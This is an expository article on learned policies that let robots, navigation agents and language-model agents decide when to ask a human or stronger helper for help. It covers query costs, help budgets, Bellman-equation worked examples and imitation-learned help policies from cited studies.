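# Learned ask-for-help policies in sequential decision-making agents

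## What an ask-for-help policy is

A learned ask-for-help policy, or help policy for short, is a rule that an agent uses at each step of a task to decide whether to continue alone or ask for help. A training procedure derives the rule from examples or from trial and error, rather than a programmer writing it as a list of conditions. The rule has to account for the time each request takes from whoever answers it. Researchers have trained such policies for navigation in simulated houses, for physical robots and, more recently, for language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

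A robot mapping a tunnel uses software to pick the next unexplored spot, plan a route and drive there. This usually works, but when debris blocks the way or the sensors degrade, the robot may stand still or keep driving over ground it has already mapped. A remote operator could free it by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head for. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a help policy for this situation in a simulator with tunnel-like terrain, then tried it on a walking robot outdoors. The human input in the training records came partly from real operators and partly from a simulated helper, a program the researchers had fitted to the behaviour of 27 people in a previous experiment. Twenty people acted as operators in the outdoor trial.

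The robot is the agent, which makes the choices. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the robot's location, its surroundings, and how much of the tunnel it has covered. In each state the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Jiang and colleagues gave +1 for a time step in which the explored area grew and −1 for a step in which it did not, with further terms for requests. An episode is one run from start to finish, and their training data contained 134 episodes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

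Together, these pieces make a Markov decision process. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and R is the reward function. "Markov" means that T depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent usually knows neither T nor R, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode.

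A robot in a tunnel, however, cannot observe the full state. It can measure its own speed, map nearby obstacles and record its recent progress, but it cannot sense what is round the bend or whether the operator is an expert or a beginner. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. One sensor reading is often not enough, because a robot that has paused for a second looks just like one that has been stuck for a minute. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave their policy a sliding window of past observations so that it could detect trends such as stagnation. Partial observability is also one of the better reasons to ask for help, because the helper may know something that the agent cannot sense.

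### Task policy, help policy and helper

The tunnel robot runs two policies. The task policy is the exploration software, which chooses where to drive. The help policy sits above it and has only two actions, to continue or to ask the operator for help. In other experiments, the helper is a program or a stronger model. Jiang and colleagues trained only the help policy and left the exploration software unchanged.

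The documentation of duo-ai, a software package for research on such pairs of agents, makes the same division under other names. In its *Problem setting*, a weak "novice" faces an unfamiliar task, an "expert" is available, and a "coordinator" decides at each step which of them chooses the next action. The software then queries the chosen agent for an ordinary action, carries it out in the environment, and returns the reward, minus a penalty if the expert acted. In the standard version, the coordinator can inspect the novice's internal computations, but the expert is a black box.

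This makes the help policy's problem a separate partially observable decision process, in which the task policy and the helper are both part of the environment. The help policy adapts to the task policy and helper it trained with, so if someone later improves the task policy or replaces the helper, the help policy is no longer in the environment it adapted to.

A single policy can also both perform the task and decide when to ask for help. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, by Vandenhof (2020), gives the agent an extra action that queries the teacher, available in any state at a fixed cost. An extra action of this kind is an ask action. The task policy is then how the agent behaves when it chooses any other action.

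### Too few requests, too many, and useless ones

An agent that asks too rarely fails at tasks it could have completed with brief help. The tunnel robot loses time or ends up where nobody can recover it. An agent that asks too often succeeds by relying on the helper's work, and a tunnel robot that asked constantly would in effect be a remote-controlled vehicle. Well before that point, Jiang and colleagues note, frequent alerts frustrate operators, distract them from their main work and cause alert fatigue, in which people stop attending to alerts. Their reward scheme scores both errors. When nobody answered a request, the robot lost a point if it then made progress by itself and gained one if it stayed stuck.

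If the operator alone decides when to step in, they have to watch the agent constantly. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) points out that needing constant attention from a human teacher takes away much of the value of automation and may be unrealistic. Operators also miss things. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), one operator of real search-and-rescue robots thought robots might have entered dangerous areas without the operators noticing. Other operators had deliberately let the robots attempt a difficult stretch before rerouting them.

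The value of a request depends partly on the unaided success probability, the chance that the agent completes the task from its present state without ever asking for help. Help adds little when that chance is high, and it may add nothing even when the chance is low, for example if the operator is a beginner who does not understand what has stopped the robot. Jiang and colleagues criticize several earlier methods for considering the robot's competence, uncertainty or risk but not how the usefulness of an intervention varies. Alongside the decision to ask, their own network learns to estimate the progress the robot would make alone and the progress likely to follow an intervention. A request makes most sense when the first estimate is low and the second is high. Their criticism seems right, but meeting it requires training data that records what happened after people helped, as well as where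 the robot failed.

### What a request brings

Sometimes an agent asks for information. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022), a survey of agents that follow spoken or written directions through buildings and streets, gives the example of a household agent that does not know which fruit a person wants and asks whether it is the banana in the refrigerator or the apple on the table. The answer reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state, but the agent still chooses every movement itself.

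Other requests bring advice on what to do next. Gu and colleagues describe agents that send a bare help signal when unsure and get back a phrase such as "go left". The tunnel operator's waypoint is also advice, but it can cover many steps, and the robot's own planner steers around obstacles on the way. Designs differ in how free the agent is to refuse advice. In the standard teacher-student setup described by da Silva and colleagues, the learner follows each suggestion blindly, but a later extension lets it refuse advice when it is confident enough in its own choice.

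A request can also hand over control for one or more steps, as in duo-ai, where the expert's action goes straight to the environment. Handing over a single step has the same effect as following advice blindly, but a longer handover does not, because the helper must understand the situation, act and then return control. duo-ai lets users set a penalty for switching between agents that is separate from the penalty for the help itself. Amir and colleagues similarly point out that taking the wheel of a self-driving car takes a person more effort than deciding whether to take it.

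These differences matter when comparing results. Usage, the amount of help in an episode, may mean the number of requests or the number of helped steps. A single request that hands over control for fifty steps adds one to the first count and fifty to the second.

### Asking to finish a task and asking to learn

An agent may ask for help to complete its current task or to improve at later ones. The tunnel robot asks in order to complete its current task, and the waypoint frees it without improving its exploration software. Much of the older literature concerns asking in order to improve, where a student agent requests actions during training so that it learns faster and can eventually manage without a teacher.

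The ask action may look identical whether the help is meant for training or for use during a task, so the surest way to tell the two apart is by what the experimenters measure. Amir and colleagues paused the training of a Pac-Man player after every 100 games and scored the student's current policy over 30 evaluation games, which it played without help, exploration or learning. A help policy for use during a task needs to be tested with the helper available and the requests counted against the result.

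Agents that ask in order to learn should ask less often over time. Da Silva and colleagues use a formula for this in simulated robot soccer, where the players advise one another while all of them are still learning, so the helpers are imperfect programs. In one version, the probability that a player asks in a given state is (1 + υ)^(−√n), where n is the number of times it has visited the state and υ is a positive constant that sets how fast the probability falls. In *Ask-AC* (2022), the agent learns when to ask an advisor, and a separate training term teaches it the advised actions in uncertain states, which reduces its need to ask there again. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) reports that a student with no stopping condition on its requests can end up "over-advised" and learn worse.

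Requests for labels or rewards also belong in this category. An agent may ask an expert what they would have done in some state, or have a person score its behaviour after a session, as in one of the methods that Amir and colleagues review. The answers don't affect the current task and are useful only for improving the next version of the policy.

### Ways of obtaining a help policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a teacher's choices from examples of what the teacher did in particular states. For a help policy, the teacher's choice is "ask" or "carry on", so someone or something must first identify when the agent should ask.

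Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct choices. The agent acts, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Many methods do this by estimating a Q-value, Q(s, a), the long-run reward expected after taking action a in state s. Since the agent must try asking many times, a simulated helper usually answers during training.

Offline reinforcement learning also learns from rewards, but only from records of past episodes. The agent may overrate actions that are rare in those records, and it can't correct the error by trying them. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such actions.

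In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions, such as issuing commands to a program, searching the web or writing to a user. Its observations and requests for help are mostly text.

Under a fixed confidence threshold, an agent asks for help whenever a confidence score falls below a number set in advance. The score might be the probability that the task policy gives to its most likely action, and it may be learned even though the cut-off is fixed. This kind of rule is the usual alternative to a learned help policy, but not every threshold in this literature concerns confidence. Jiang and colleagues tested their policy against an alarm that went off when the robot had moved less than four centimetres for more than twelve seconds, or when the explored area had not grown over ten seconds. Because this alarm depends on movement and progress, it can go off even when the robot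 is fully confident in a bad plan.

### Origins

In some early work on trainable agents, the trainer decided when to give help. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), a human teacher chose when to step in and what to suggest. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994), an observer watched the learner and occasionally wrote suggestions in a simple programming language, which the method inserted directly into the agent's utility function.

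Other agents started the exchange themselves. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes two ways of doing this. Some systems asked the instructor to verify or alter every reasoning step, which misses nothing but requires the instructor to examine every step. Huffman and Laird's own system, Instructo-Soar, took typed English instructions and asked for help only at an impasse, a point where it didn't know how to go on. It asked less often as it learned. Huffman and Laird acknowledged that an agent that does a task correctly but inefficiently never reaches an impasse, so it never asks for help. A tunnel robot that keeps re-mapping the same passage is in much the same position.

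Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, brought the request into reinforcement learning. The helper was an automated teacher of moderate skill, according to da Silva and colleagues, who add that too much advice could hamper the learner. As Amir and colleagues describe Clouse's rule, the agent looks at the spread of its Q-values in the present state,

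max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where both the maximum and the minimum run over the available actions, and asks when the spread is smaller than a set number. If all actions look about equally good, the agent presumably does not know which to take. This is already a fixed confidence threshold, and it has an ambiguity that later work had to face, because the actions may look alike for the plain reason that the choice does not matter. Amir and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, which asks when the spread is large and a mistake would therefore be costly. In their Pac-Man experiments, with a previously trained program as teacher, neither version did significantly better than the other. What did stand out was a rule under which the teacher watched every move and corrected mistakes in important states. After 200 training games it brought the student to an average score of about 3,056, against 2,688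 for the next best rule. Amir and colleagues put the gap down to the teacher's better knowledge of the game. A student early in training has poor Q-values, and those are the same values it must use to judge whether it needs advice.

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) introduced a limit on how many times the teacher, again a program, could give advice. They found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. Da Silva and colleagues credit Torrey and Taylor with the teacher-student framework, but Amir and colleagues trace it to Clouse.

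In navigation research, agents began asking for help during the task itself rather than during training. Gu and colleagues describe two systems from 2019, VNLA and HANNA, in which an agent searches for objects indoors and may ask for help. The help comes from a predefined script in VNLA and from a neural network in HANNA. CVDN, a dataset from the same year, contains dialogues between pairs of people, recorded for developing agents that ask in full sentences. In robotics, Jiang and colleagues trace how the trigger for asking changed from an expected drop in performance (2017) to states that might be irreversible (2022) and then to uncertainty in the robot's own policy (2024).

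Language-model agents can ask a user questions in ordinary text, without a special help signal. This makes asking easier to build in, but it is also harder to count because the experimenter has to decide whether requests for missing facts, requests for permission, or both count as ask actions.

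## Asking as an action with a price

After defining what counts as a request, an experimenter makes three changes to the Markov decision process. These add an ask action to the agent's ordinary ones, add a second branch to the transition function for what happens after a request, and subtract a fixed query cost r from the reward for each request. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for language-model agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The helper was not a person but either a stronger model or a tree search that compared several candidate actions.

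### The two branches

Take an agent whose task policy no longer changes. If it acts alone in state s, the task policy picks action a with probability π(a | s) and the environment responds, so the chance of landing in state s′ is

P_alone(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

If it asks and the helper picks the action, the helper's probabilities h(a | s) replace those of the task policy:

P_ask(s′ | s) = Σ_a h(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

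Both lines use the same transition function T and differ only in who chooses the action. For a waypoint or a longer handover, s′ is the state in which the agent gets control back. Experimenters rarely know π, h and T well enough to write these sums out, so they estimate the two branches from runs with and without help.

Suppose that success at the end of the task earns 1, failure earns 0, and each request costs r. The value V(s) is the highest expected total that any help policy can collect from s onwards. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the states that may come next:

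V_alone(s) = γ Σ P_alone(s′ | s) V(s′)

V_ask(s) = −r + γ Σ P_ask(s′ | s) V(s′)

V(s) = max{V_alone(s), V_ask(s)}

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. Training methods often add further rewards to speed up learning, but the query cost alone is enough to make asking a trade-off.

The V(s′) on the right-hand side covers the rest of the episode, including later requests, so the agent compares asking now with acting alone now and perhaps asking later. The unaided success probability, by contrast, assumes that the agent never gets help. When the same policy chooses both requests and ordinary actions, as in Vandenhof's agent, V_alone is a maximum over the ordinary actions instead of an average under π.

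### When the answer changes only what the agent knows

When a robot asks only for information, such as which corridor it is in, the request does not change its location. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) studied an extreme version in which the environment provides no observations. In any state, the agent can consult an oracle that reveals the exact state for a fixed cost. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor.

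People are often out, and they make mistakes. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, put both facts into the model. Their robot moves through a building and can ask only the person at its present location. Asking leaves the state unchanged with probability 1. The person in state s responds with probability v_s, and a response is correct with probability u_s, so the robot receives

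- the correct answer with probability v_s u_s,
- a wrong answer with probability v_s (1 − u_s),
- no answer with probability 1 − v_s.

The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. After observation o it multiplies b(s) by the chance of getting o in state s, then rescales the results to sum to one. The ask branch of the Bellman equation now runs over answers:

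V_ask(b) = −(expected cost) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, ask) V(b_o),

where b_o is the belief after hearing o. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the robot does next.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the model on a five-state problem with two simulated office occupants. The robot's first move takes it to one office with probability 0.75 and to the other with probability 0.25, and it can't tell which it has reached. The next move that earns 10 points from one office loses 10 from the other. A robot that assumes it is in the more likely office earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points on average. If it asked and the occupants always responded correctly, it would earn 10 points minus 1 for the question, or 9. Getting no reply is also evidence of the robot's location when the occupants differ in availability. With response rates of 0.7 at the more likely office and 0.4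 at the other, it lowers the robot's belief that it is in the more likely office from 0.75 to 0.6.

Repeated readings from a noisy sensor average out its errors, but Rosenthal and colleagues assume that repeating a question to the same person produces the same response. A robot that gets no answer therefore takes its best ordinary action instead of asking again. The researchers also planned a route through a model of their own building, using a map with 37 offices and availability figures from a study of 78 real offices. The resulting policy took a longer route past occupants who were more often in their offices.

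Later work kept much of this structure. *HARPS* (2021) also describes a human "sensor" by fixed availability and accuracy rates that the robot knows beforehand. Its error model does not account for similarity between answers, so a wrong answer is no more likely to be a neighbouring compass direction than a distant one. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) mentions a robot that asks narrower questions, about a particular object rather than the full state.

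### Expected success and expected requests

Back in the fully observed version, the total reward has two parts. Let S(s) be the expected success from state s under some policy and M(s) the expected number of requests. Every request costs r, so

V(s) = S(s) − r M(s).

At γ = 1, S is the probability of success and M is the average usage from s onward. A smaller γ gives later events less weight in both, so M understates how often the agent will ask.

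Each branch of the Bellman equation splits in the same way. If the agent asks, its expected success is S_ask(s) = γ Σ P_ask(s′ | s) S(s′) and its expected requests are M_ask(s) = 1 + γ Σ P_ask(s′ | s) M(s′), where the 1 is the present request. The formulas for S_alone and M_alone use P_alone and have no added 1. Asking is better when S_ask − r M_ask exceeds S_alone − r M_alone, which rearranges to

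S_ask(s) − S_alone(s) > r [M_ask(s) − M_alone(s)].

The agent should ask when the gain in success exceeds the price times the increase in the total number of requests. Asking once doesn't always increase the total by one. If a timely waypoint spares the robot two later requests, the total falls by one, and asking is worthwhile even with no gain in success. If help leads the robot to a place where more help is worth having, the total rises by more than one, because the first request in effect commits the robot to others.

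### A worked example

Suppose a robot stands at a fork, state A. One way leads to B, a passable tunnel, and the other to C, a collapsed tunnel. Acting alone, the robot reaches each with probability 0.5. If it asks for help at the fork, the helper's better knowledge raises the probability of reaching B to 0.8. From B, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 alone and 0.95 with help. From C, it succeeds with probability 0.2 either way, because advice can't clear the collapse. Each request carries a penalty of r = 0.1, and γ is 1.

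The calculation starts at B and C and works back to A. At B, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, less than the 0.9 the robot gets by acting alone. At C, asking is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, less than the 0.2 it gets by acting alone. The robot should therefore ask at neither. At A, acting alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while asking is worth −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66. The best policy is to ask once, at A, and then act alone at B or C.

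| Where the robot asks | Success S | Requests M | Value at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C only | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| Everywhere | 0.80 | 2 | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.76 | 1 | 0.66 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.62 |

A threshold on the unaided success probability can produce only the first four rows. The robot's unaided chances are 0.2 at C, 0.55 at A and 0.9 at B, so any threshold high enough to make it ask at A also makes it ask at C, where it loses 0.1 by asking and gains nothing. This happens in a fifth of episodes, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.64 and 0.66. Better confidence estimates would not close the gap, because the estimates here are already exact.

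Ranking the states by how much help increases success works, provided there are records of what happens after help. The gain is 0.21 at A, 0.05 at B and 0 at C, so the best policy sets the threshold for asking anywhere between 0.05 and 0.21. At A the gain comes entirely from where the robot goes next, so a score of the current state's difficulty would miss it.

Thresholds do well when help is most useful where the agent is weakest. Suppose the helper could raise the chance of success at C to 0.5. The best policy would then ask at A and C, for a value of 0.70, and a threshold between 0.55 and 0.9 would reproduce it exactly.

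The example also reveals a slip in Min and colleagues' algebra. They describe the asking rule in words much as above, but their formula multiplies each request count by the matching probability of success before taking the difference. The Bellman equation does not produce these weights. With them, the robot would keep asking at A up to a price of about 0.28 (0.21 ÷ 0.76), although asking there is worthwhile only up to 0.21.

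### From a help budget to a price

Managers are more likely to know how many interruptions their staff can handle than how much additional task success would justify one interruption. They can set a help budget m, and the goal is then to find the policy with the highest S whose average number of requests M is at most m. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price. Subtract a charge r for each request above the limit and credit the same amount for each one below it, which gives the objective

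S − r(M − m) = S − rM + rm.

The last term is the same for every policy, so for any given r the best policy is the one that solves the priced problem. Let V(r) be the value at the start when the price is r. The right r minimizes V(r) + rm, and that minimum equals the highest success the budget allows.

In the example, V(r) is the highest of three straight lines, 0.80 − 1.8r, 0.76 − r and 0.55. The slope of each line is minus the average number of requests. Below r = 0.05, the robot asks at A and B and makes 1.8 requests on average. Between 0.05 and 0.21 it asks only at A, making 1 request, and above 0.21 it never asks. Usage therefore falls in steps as the price rises. Raising the price from 0.06 to 0.20 doesn't change the number of requests, but raising it slightly more, past 0.21, stops them altogether.

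An average budget of 1.4 requests falls between two steps. The sum V(r) + 1.4r is smallest at r = 0.05, where it equals 0.71 + 0.07 = 0.78. No deterministic policy reaches 0.78 success within the budget. The best one asks only at A, which succeeds 0.76 of the time and leaves 0.4 of a request unused. The robot can reach 0.78 by tossing a fair coin before each episode to decide whether to ask only at A or at both A and B, which averages 1.4 requests. Tossing the coin on arrival at B gives the same figures.

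Finding the right price therefore doesn't fully determine how often the agent asks. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why in general terms. At the critical price, the policies on either side of the step and all mixtures of them are equally good, so an agent trained at r = 0.05 could make 1 request or 1.8 and be optimal either way. The post also notes that engineers may find it hard to justify a system that decides at random, for reasons of accountability and reproducibility. That seems a fair worry for a robot that sometimes calls an operator and sometimes doesn't in the same situation.

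The steps come from the mathematics, not from anything about people. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, found the same plateaus in a scheduling problem where sensors share a radio link. They also found a budget that only a randomized schedule could use fully. They proved that with K sensors, each under its own limit, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic components is enough, which means at most two components for a single limit on requests.

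Limiting the average number of requests also does not limit the number in each episode. Under the coin toss at B, 40 per cent of episodes use two requests, which is too many for an operator who can manage only one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that a bound on expected cost does not directly express whether an agent stays within its budget in each case. A hard limit per episode requires including the number of requests left in the state. The query cost can then be zero, because a request used now is unavailable later. With one request per episode, the robot should use it at the fork, for a success rate of 0.76, rather than save it for B, which would lower the rate to 0.575.

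In practice, the price comes from a search. Min and colleagues tried values of the price, r, on a table of recorded transitions until the predicted number of requests met the budget. The quality of the table limits the accuracy of the prediction. On the harder of their two kinds of task, the prediction matched the test result at the highest of three prices, with 0.4 requests per task in both. At the lowest price, the prediction was 1.1 requests per task, but the agent made 2.2 in the test.

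### Pricing a person's attention

A single r has to represent all the drawbacks of asking a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) separates these drawbacks. In its running example, an agent buys goods for a manager and does not know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent can search the records, ask the manager, or do work that does not depend on the answer, such as computing what each supplier would cost.

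The model assigns a cost of w to each period in which the task remains unfinished, c to each search, κ to each question submitted (for the interruption), and η to each answer (for the manager's time). The manager is free in any period with probability a. A question stays pending until the manager takes it up, and the agent may keep searching in the meantime. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question and incurs κ but not η.

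The state consists of the work left, the number of failed searches, and whether the question is unasked, pending or settled. Failed searches matter because each one makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds an answer that is there. After k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

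When p and α lie strictly between 0 and 1, q(k) keeps falling until no further search is worth its cost, so the number of states is finite. States also change in only one direction, towards less work, more failed searches, or a question submitted or settled. A computer can therefore work backwards from the finished states, taking the lowest-cost choice in each, as in the A-B-C example. This method computes an optimal policy from probabilities that Wang and colleagues assume the system already knows, without learning from experience.

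For an agent with no other work left, the solution comes down to two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after asking. With a question pending and the manager busy, another search pays when

q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods at w each. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the agent keeps searching until it has failed five times. It should ask at once if the interruption fee κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, and after six if κ is 60. Even a very large fee only delays asking, because the task cannot end without the missing fact.

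Having other work to do can make the agent ask sooner. Suppose that all the charges except c are 1, that c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, and that one search settles whether the records hold the answer, with even odds. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because its expected cost is 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. With one unit of other work, it should ask first, at an expected cost of 3.55 rather than 3.60, because the manager can answer while the agent works. The chance that the manager has to answer then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Low usage on its own is therefore a poor sign of good judgement, as Wang and colleagues also conclude.

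When several agents share one manager, each answer keeps the others waiting. Wang and colleagues measure this effect by solving every pair of tasks exactly, once with a shared manager and once with a manager each, and taking the difference in cost. If two agents can do nothing but wait for an answer, the difference is the smaller delay cost multiplied by the average wait, min(w₁, w₂)/a. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager who is free half the time (a = 0.5), the difference is 2. The cost of a question therefore depends on which other tasks are in the queue. In one of their examples, the manager should answer an urgent task before one other task, but adding a third task reverses the order of the first two.

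Their method adds up these pairwise costs and picks the next step with the lowest total. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum, and 1.87 per cent above in the worst case. A version that ignored the queue was 1.24 per cent above the optimum on average and 21 per cent above in the worst case. Three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking, did far worse. None of the three used a confidence score, so the comparison doesn't test fixed confidence thresholds.

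In a smaller test, a language model did the procurement work and a script played the manager. When the manager was rarely free and searching was expensive, the pairwise prices saved 11.2 per cent compared with the version that ignored the queue, with a standard deviation of 27.2 points across ten sets of tasks. This is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the predicted 9.4 per cent. Errors in the assumed probabilities can hurt performance more. When the method underestimated the probability that the manager was free by 0.2, its worst result was 10.26 per cent above the optimum.

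### What a constant cost leaves out

Some of what a constant r omits is easy to add. If interruptions are more disruptive for some people or at some moments, r can vary with the state, and the Bellman equation keeps its form. In the split into S and M, M then has to be the expected total charge instead of a count of requests, so a limit on M is no longer a limit on how often the agent asks.

Designers still have to decide what cost to assign to an unanswered request. Rosenthal and colleagues assign none, because they assume the request bothered nobody, and they point out that this lets the robot try people who are less likely to respond. Wang and colleagues apply the cost κ as soon as the agent submits the question. The second choice seems more accurate for an operator with a screen full of alerts, because an alert can distract a person who never answers it.

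A penalty for asking is harder to model when it depends on earlier requests. Someone already handling one agent's question can often take a second with little extra effort, and Wang and colleagues list such sessions among the things their model lacks. Alert fatigue may have the opposite effect, making later requests in a long run less valuable. In both cases, the state must include a record of recent requests for the process to remain Markov. The agent may be unable to observe part of that record. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), for example, the operator's trust in the robot is a hidden state that changes with the robot's decisions to ask or act alone.

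## Learning to ask by copying a teacher

Using the Bellman equation to decide whether a request is worthwhile requires estimating how the rest of the episode would go with and without help. Early work on interactive navigation avoided that calculation. During training, a program called a help-requesting teacher, which had access to the map and the goal, marked the steps at which the agent needed help, and the help policy learned to reproduce the marks. This is imitation learning, and a similar method is now used to train some language models. The teacher is used only during training, whereas the helper answers requests both during training and afterwards.

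### A teacher that knows the map

In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find household objects in a simulator made from camera scans of 90 real buildings. A typical task is to find a towel in the kitchen. The agent isn't given a map or its location. It gets one camera image at a time and can turn left or right, look up or down, go forward, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within two metres of the right object.

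Nguyen and colleagues used a simulated helper, which they call the advisor, instead of a person. The advisor looks up the next four moves along the shortest path and puts them into words, such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps". The agent then has to interpret the words, and may misunderstand them.

The agent pays no query cost but has a help budget for each episode,

B = τT / k,

where T is the number of steps allowed, k = 4 is the number of moves in each answer, and τ = 0.4 is the share of steps that may be helped. An episode of 25 steps gives B = 2.5, which the software rounds up or down at random, so the agent gets two or three requests.

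Each training step goes as follows.

1. The task policy reads the goal and the image and gives each move a tentative probability.
2. The help policy takes the image, these probabilities, some of the task policy's internal values and the remaining budget, and computes the probability of asking.
3. The teacher decides whether the agent asks. Its decision replaces the help policy's.
4. If the agent asks and has budget left, the advisor's answer goes in front of the goal text, and the task policy computes its probabilities again.
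5. For four steps after a request, the agent makes the correct moves, supplied by a shortest-path program. Otherwise it draws a move from the task policy's probabilities.
6. Training adjusts the task policy towards the correct move and the help policy towards the teacher's decision.

The fifth step prevents the agent's training from conflicting with the advisor's directions. If the advisor says to turn left and the agent turns right, the rest of the directions no longer lead to the goal. Training the agent to correct its course at that point might teach it to ignore the advisor. But this step also means the agent never practises recovering from a misread answer. The help policy has a similar problem, since the agent doesn't see the results of that policy's own decisions until the test.

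An optimal teacher would be expensive to compute, because the best moment to ask depends on a task policy that keeps changing during training. Nguyen and colleagues wrote five rules instead. The teacher asks for help when

- the agent is more than 8 metres from the shortest path;
- the task policy is "confused", meaning that the entropy of its probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) is within 1.0 of the value for equally likely moves;
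- the agent has stayed at the same location for nine steps;
- the remaining requests are at least as many as the remaining steps; or
- the agent is at a goal, but its most likely move is to go forward.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate agent for each way of deciding when to ask, and gave every agent that could ask the same budget. They tested the agents on new tasks in the training buildings and on tasks in buildings the agents had never entered.

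| When the agent asks | Success, known buildings | Success, new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At every step from the start until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned help policy decides | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the teacher's rules decide | 52.3% | 35.0% |

The help policy copied its teacher almost perfectly, and both did clearly better than random asking. However, the agents could receive directions for up to 40 per cent of their steps. The trained agent also made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of the episode.

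Having to interpret the advisor's verbal directions barely lowered the agent's success rate. When the advisor overrode the agent's moves directly and also gave the directions, the agent succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time in new buildings, almost the same as with directions alone. With direct control and no directions, it succeeded 32.2 per cent of the time, so the directions seem to have also given the agent useful information about the task.

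### Which rules did the work

Two of the five rules, the one about distance from the shortest path and the one about walking past the goal, require the map. These two rules justify having a teacher, because an agent in a new building can't apply them itself. It can check the other three at any time from its own probabilities, movements and budget.

An appendix to the same paper gives results for a teacher that used only some of the rules. With the three that need no map, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of tasks in new buildings, slightly more than the 34.5 per cent with all five. With only the two map-based rules, it succeeded in 5.6 to 8.8 per cent, depending on the distance that counted as straying. An agent that never asked for help succeeded in 6.4 per cent.

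This considerably weakens the case for the learned policy. The help policy did well by imitating rules that a programmer could have run directly, including a fixed confidence threshold. The reason for training on labels was to give the agent knowledge that only the teacher had, but that knowledge barely carried over to new buildings.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The set of training buildings was small, and by the end of training the agent had memorized its tasks and rarely made mistakes. An agent that rarely strays from the path produces few examples labelled "ask", so the help policy learns to carry on without asking. The agent makes many more mistakes in an unfamiliar building, but its help policy learned when mistakes were rare.

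### Labels in hindsight

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) changed both the help and the labels. Its system, HANNA, uses the same kind of simulated building, but the helpers have fixed locations and the agent can ask only when it is within two metres of one. Each helper has a set of routes, and it answers with written directions for part of a route and a picture of the place where the agent should leave that route. People had written the directions earlier for another dataset, although the survey by Gu and colleagues attributes HANNA's help to a neural network. A program, not a person, responds to the agent's situation, by picking the route that passes closest to the goal.

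The labels depend on three conditions:

- *lost*: the agent will not get any closer to its target during the rest of the episode;
- *uncertain and wrong*: the entropy of the task policy's probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is at least 0.25, and its most likely move is not the correct one;
- *never asked*: the agent has not already asked at this location.

The teacher labels a step "ask" if the agent has never asked there and is either lost or both uncertain and wrong. Whether an agent is lost in this sense depends on what happens later in the episode, so the teacher waits until the episode ends and then labels every step at once.

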